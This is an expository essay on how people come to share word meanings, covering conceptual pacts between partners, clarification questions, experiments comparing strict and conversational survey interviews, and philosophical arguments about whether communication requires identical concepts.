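A name agreed with one partner may mean nothing to the next. In a study by Deanna Wilkes-Gibbs and Clark that Hawkins and colleagues describe, speakers describing shapes got a new listener after six rounds. They went back to long descriptions, which each new pair then shortened again. Listeners rarely picked the wrong shape at any stage (about 2.3% of the time), so speakers evidently judged quite well how much each partner needed to hear.

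Whole communities come to share words, which would be hard to explain if every pact ended with the conversation. A stranger can order an espresso in any American café and get roughly the drink she expects. Nicolas Fay and colleagues looked for the shift from pacts between partners to shared conventions in groups of eight people who played a game like Pictionary, where one player draws a concept and the other identifies it. Each person played with all seven others in turn. With the first few new partners, people started over with new drawings, as Wilkes-Gibbs and Clark would have predicted. With later partners, their first drawings were increasingly similar to the ones they had settled on before. The study had only four groups, and the similarity of drawings is hard to measure, so Hawkins and colleagues tested the same idea with words in a larger online experiment.

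They explain the gradual change as an inference at two levels. A person learns how each partner uses a word, and from several partners she learns how people in general use it. A simplified example shows why this takes time. Suppose Carol thinks the share of people who would call a shape "the martini" is equally likely to be anything from none to all. After one partner uses the name, she should give the next a 2/3 chance of using it. The chance rises to 4/5 after three such partners and 8/9 after seven. In practice, a partner who picked up the name from Carol would be weaker evidence than one who thought of it alone.

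Davidson drew a more radical conclusion from the same flexibility. In 1986 he distinguished the expectations about words that people bring to a conversation from the ones they arrive at during it. He thought only the second kind have to match, and he denied that there is any such thing as a language. Hawkins and colleagues think he was right about how far people adapt but wrong to abandon conventions. Strangers in a café need conventions because they don't have six rounds in which to work out what a word like "espresso" means.

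### Noticing that something is wrong

People also ask when they haven't understood something. Clark and Brennan (1991), in *Grounding in communication*, point out that speakers can't know whether they have been understood until the listener gives them some evidence. In their example, a man asks Barbara whether she has a car. She says, "have a car?", he says, "yeah", and she answers, "no." Her first reply shows him that she hasn't understood yet, and her "no" shows that she now has, because it answers his question.

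Suppose the listener with the eight concepts asks whenever the speaker's word fits both of the things in view or neither, and that asking always settles which one the speaker means. He asks in 29% of cases, and his success rate rises to 93%.

| What the listener does | Same lexicon | Different lexicons |
|---|---|---|
| Chooses among all eight concepts | 50% | 37.5% |
| Sees the right thing and one other | 93% | 79% |
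| Also allows for a different lexicon | 93% | 89% |
| Sees two things and asks when in doubt | 100% | 93% |

In the remaining 7% of cases, her word, as he uses it, fits only the wrong one of the two things. For example, she means 4 and says "B", and the other thing in view is 3 or 5. He has no reason to ask, because the exchange looks like a success to him, and she has no reason to explain, because she has used the right word as she uses it. Neither will find out about the mistake unless one of them sees what the other does next. Asking therefore removes every failure that comes from having too few words, but not every failure that comes from using them differently.

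Two people with matching lexicons who never ask a question succeed 93% of the time. Two people whose lexicons differ but who ask when in doubt succeed just as often, so success rates alone don't show which pair has matching lexicons.

Speakers sometimes show that they are having trouble without meaning to. Conrad, in *Conversational Interviewing*, summarises a 2012 study in which survey answers given with hesitations were less reliable than fluent ones. In face-to-face interviews, looking away was also a sign of a less reliable answer. A listener who notices these signs can offer help before being asked. But someone who is confident in the wrong interpretation probably won't hesitate.

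### Does babysitting for two families count as two jobs?

Survey interviewers often can't use any of these remedies. To make answers comparable, many survey organisations require interviewers to read every question exactly as written. If a respondent asks what a word means, the strictest rules allow the interviewer only to repeat the question or say something like "whatever it means to you".

The designers of official surveys have particular meanings in mind. In one American government survey, babysitting for several families counts as one job. In another, a lodger counts as living in the house, but a child who is away at college does not. Researchers can therefore check whether respondents understood a question as its designers intended, which is seldom possible in ordinary conversation.

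*How Interviewers' Conversational Flexibility Affects the Accuracy of Survey Data*, by Conrad and Schober, describes an experiment that they published in full in 1997. Professional interviewers telephoned people in a laboratory and asked 12 questions from government surveys about work, housing and purchases. The respondents answered about invented people and houses, using floor plans, receipts and short descriptions that the interviewers could not see. Half of the cases were simple and half were complicated. For the question "How many half bathrooms are there in this house?", the simple floor plan showed a small room with a toilet and a sink. In the complicated plan, the room had only one fixture, so it didn't count as a half bathroom under the official definition, which requires two.

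All 22 interviewers studied the official definitions. Half then followed the strict rules, while the other half read out the question and could say whatever they liked to make sure the respondent understood it.

| | Strict interviews | Conversational interviews |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers, simple cases | 97% | 98% |
| Correct answers, complicated cases | 28% | 87% |
| Median length | 3.4 minutes | 11.5 minutes |

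In the strict interviews, the same people answered questions about simple cases almost perfectly but got most of the complicated ones wrong. Anyone who checked only the simple cases would have concluded that respondents and designers meant the same thing by "half bathroom". The wording was ordinary, and the survey organisations had tested the questions beforehand.

Conrad and Schober built the complicated cases around details of the official definitions, where the designers' concepts were likely to differ from other people's, so the 28% doesn't mean that people misunderstand most survey questions. Such a low score may even be a sign that the respondents agreed with one another. On a yes-or-no question, people guessing at random would be right about half the time. For the score to be much lower, most respondents would have to share an interpretation that the designers didn't intend.

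Many of the errors must have passed without comment. In about 70% of exchanges in the strict interviews, the interviewer read the question and the respondent just answered it. Only half of the cases were simple, so at least two in five of the complicated ones must have been handled this way too.

Even people who could get help did not always ask for it. Respondents who thought "half bathroom" was clear had no reason to ask what it meant. In the conversational interviews, respondents asked for help with 39% of the complicated cases, and interviewers volunteered it in another 51%. An interviewer who waited for questions would have missed more than half of the cases that needed an explanation. The interviewers could not see the floor plans, yet they hardly ever explained anything when the case was simple.

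*Misunderstanding Standardized Language in Research Interviews* (Schober, Conrad and Fricker, 2004) compared ways of explaining words in interview questions, in a study of 109 respondents. Some interviewers explained a word only when a respondent asked, while others also did so whenever they thought it necessary. Within each group, some had to read out the official definition and others could put it in their own words. Respondents understood the questions better when interviewers explained on request in their own words, and best when interviewers also offered explanations unasked. As an example of when discussion is needed, the paper describes a man who has bought tyres for his pick-up truck and is asked whether he has bought car tyres. He may not share the designers' view of whether truck tyres count, and neither he nor the interviewer can tell from the question alone whether he does.

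How much these errors matter depends on how common complicated cases are. If one household in ten had a complicated case, strict interviews would give the right answer 90% of the time and conversational ones 97%, but the conversational interviews would take considerably longer. Conrad and Schober expect that interviewers with more practice would be faster. But the wrong answers may not cancel out. If most parents with a child away at college counted the child as living at home, a survey would overestimate household size no matter how many people it reached. Official unemployment and inflation figures depend on survey answers like these.

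Later studies found similar effects outside the laboratory. In one that Conrad summarises, a national sample answered the same ten questions twice, the first time in a strict interview. People whose second interview was conversational changed their answers more often than those who had a second strict interview, and gave reasons closer to the official definitions. Another worry was that conversational interviewing would make answers depend more on the interviewer. *Can Conversational Interviewing Improve Survey Response Quality without Increasing Interviewer Effects?* (West, Conrad and colleagues, 2018) found little sign of this in a national face-to-face survey, and the answers again improved.

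### Must both people have the same concept?

If I tell you there is a spider in the bath and you believe me, it is natural to say that you now believe what I believe. Jerry Fodor took this literally and held that communication requires both people to have the same content in mind. He and Ernest Lepore used this requirement to argue against holism, the view that a word's meaning depends on its relations to all the other words a person knows. No two people know exactly the same words or connect them in exactly the same way, so if holism were true, they would never mean the same thing by any word, and nobody could communicate. Since people do communicate, Fodor and Lepore concluded that holism is false.

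Holists can also drop the requirement that people share identical meanings to communicate. Grindrod and colleagues argue that similar meanings are enough, and that changes in one part of a language needn't spread very far. They tested this by giving a simple language model Gertrude Stein's 522,000-word novel *The Making of Americans*, then adding an Ernest Hemingway short story of fewer than 1,500 words. Stein uses "glass" twice, and Hemingway uses it five times in a story set in a café. The word's closest neighbours in the model changed from "chandeliers" and "prisms" to "saucer" and "waiter". "Know", which Stein uses 1,405 times and Hemingway three times, kept the same nine nearest neighbours in the same order, although the distances all changed slightly.

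Adding a philosophy encyclopedia of 21 million words to a Wikipedia sample of 143 million gave a similar result. The neighbours of "can" hardly changed, while those of "atomism", which is rare in the Wikipedia sample, changed noticeably. So a holistic system can be stable in the parts people use most. But in each test the second collection contained all of the first. Two people are more like two collections that partly overlap, so their words could differ more than this.

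Grindrod and colleagues suggest that there may be no fixed threshold for how similar two people's meanings must be for communication to succeed, because success comes in degrees. In their example, you ask me whether I like peas, and I say yes. You then cook marrowfat peas, which I dislike. We understood "peas" slightly differently all along, but neither of us would have called it a failure of communication if you had cooked a kind I like. They add that if there is a threshold, the way to find it is to observe when people complain.

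The survey experiment is a problem for this second suggestion because complaints can reveal only the differences that people notice. The respondents who counted a room with one fixture had no complaint, so in a real survey the designers would never have learned of the mistake.

Kabbach and Herbelot (2022), in *Language without shared meaning*, go further and say that people need not share meanings at all. Two people can agree that kittens are cute without agreeing on why, or on the age at which a kitten becomes a cat. In conversation, they can observe only whether they openly conflict. Kabbach and Herbelot therefore think that people negotiate how to use words, and that each person privately finds some way to satisfy what was negotiated. They call this coordination, and reserve "communication" for cases where meanings are strictly the same. As evidence that coordination without shared meanings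 is possible, they cite their own earlier work with computer models of word meaning. When they aligned two models on some words, the models did not necessarily become more alike overall, and sometimes the match depended on peculiarities of one model.

They also speculate that differences in people's concepts are useful. A group whose members think differently may be more likely to solve a new problem, and the others can copy a new tool without thinking about it the way its inventor did. They have not tested this hypothesis.

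Part of the disagreement with Fodor is about the word "communication". But Kabbach and Herbelot's own example requires more agreement than their title suggests. They accept that you and I have to agree that the animal in front of us is called a cat and not a dog. To keep agreeing about other animals without consulting each other, we need concepts that sort most of the animals we meet in the same way. So coordinated use requires concepts that apply to the same things in the cases that come up, though the concepts needn't be identical.

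A better reason to want identical concepts is that people combine what they learn from different sources. Suppose one friend says that everything in a box is an insect, and another says that all insects have six legs. You conclude that everything in the box has six legs. If the first friend counts spiders as insects, your conclusion may be false even though each statement was true given what the speaker meant by "insect". To avoid this, the two friends' concepts must agree about everything in the box, and it isn't enough for each to be similar to yours. They may still disagree about other animals, so even this reasoning requires less agreement than Fodor did.

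### What success is evidence of

Wentworth and Lorell inferred that because people understand stories, words must select matching variables in their heads. This inference is sound only up to a point. If Carol says that the fox jumped, and Alice and Bob both look at the fox, their concepts of a fox agree well enough to tell it from whatever else was there. That shows very little agreement if the only other animal was a hen, but a good deal more if there were also a jackal and a small reddish dog.

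Success is also stronger evidence of shared concepts when people have had no chance to adapt to each other. In the colour game, pairs with widely shared colours succeeded 67% of the time in the first round and 91% in the last. The first-round figure is better evidence of what strangers have in common, because much of the last-round success came from a code that the players worked out together. The café customer's success in getting her espresso at the first attempt is also good evidence, because she and the barista have never met and probably asked each other no questions.

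To learn from conversation how far two people's concepts match, a researcher should therefore give them unfamiliar cases and close alternatives, forbid questions, and give no feedback. The strict survey interviews came close to these conditions in the complicated cases, and accuracy fell to 28%, but everyday conversation is usually much easier.
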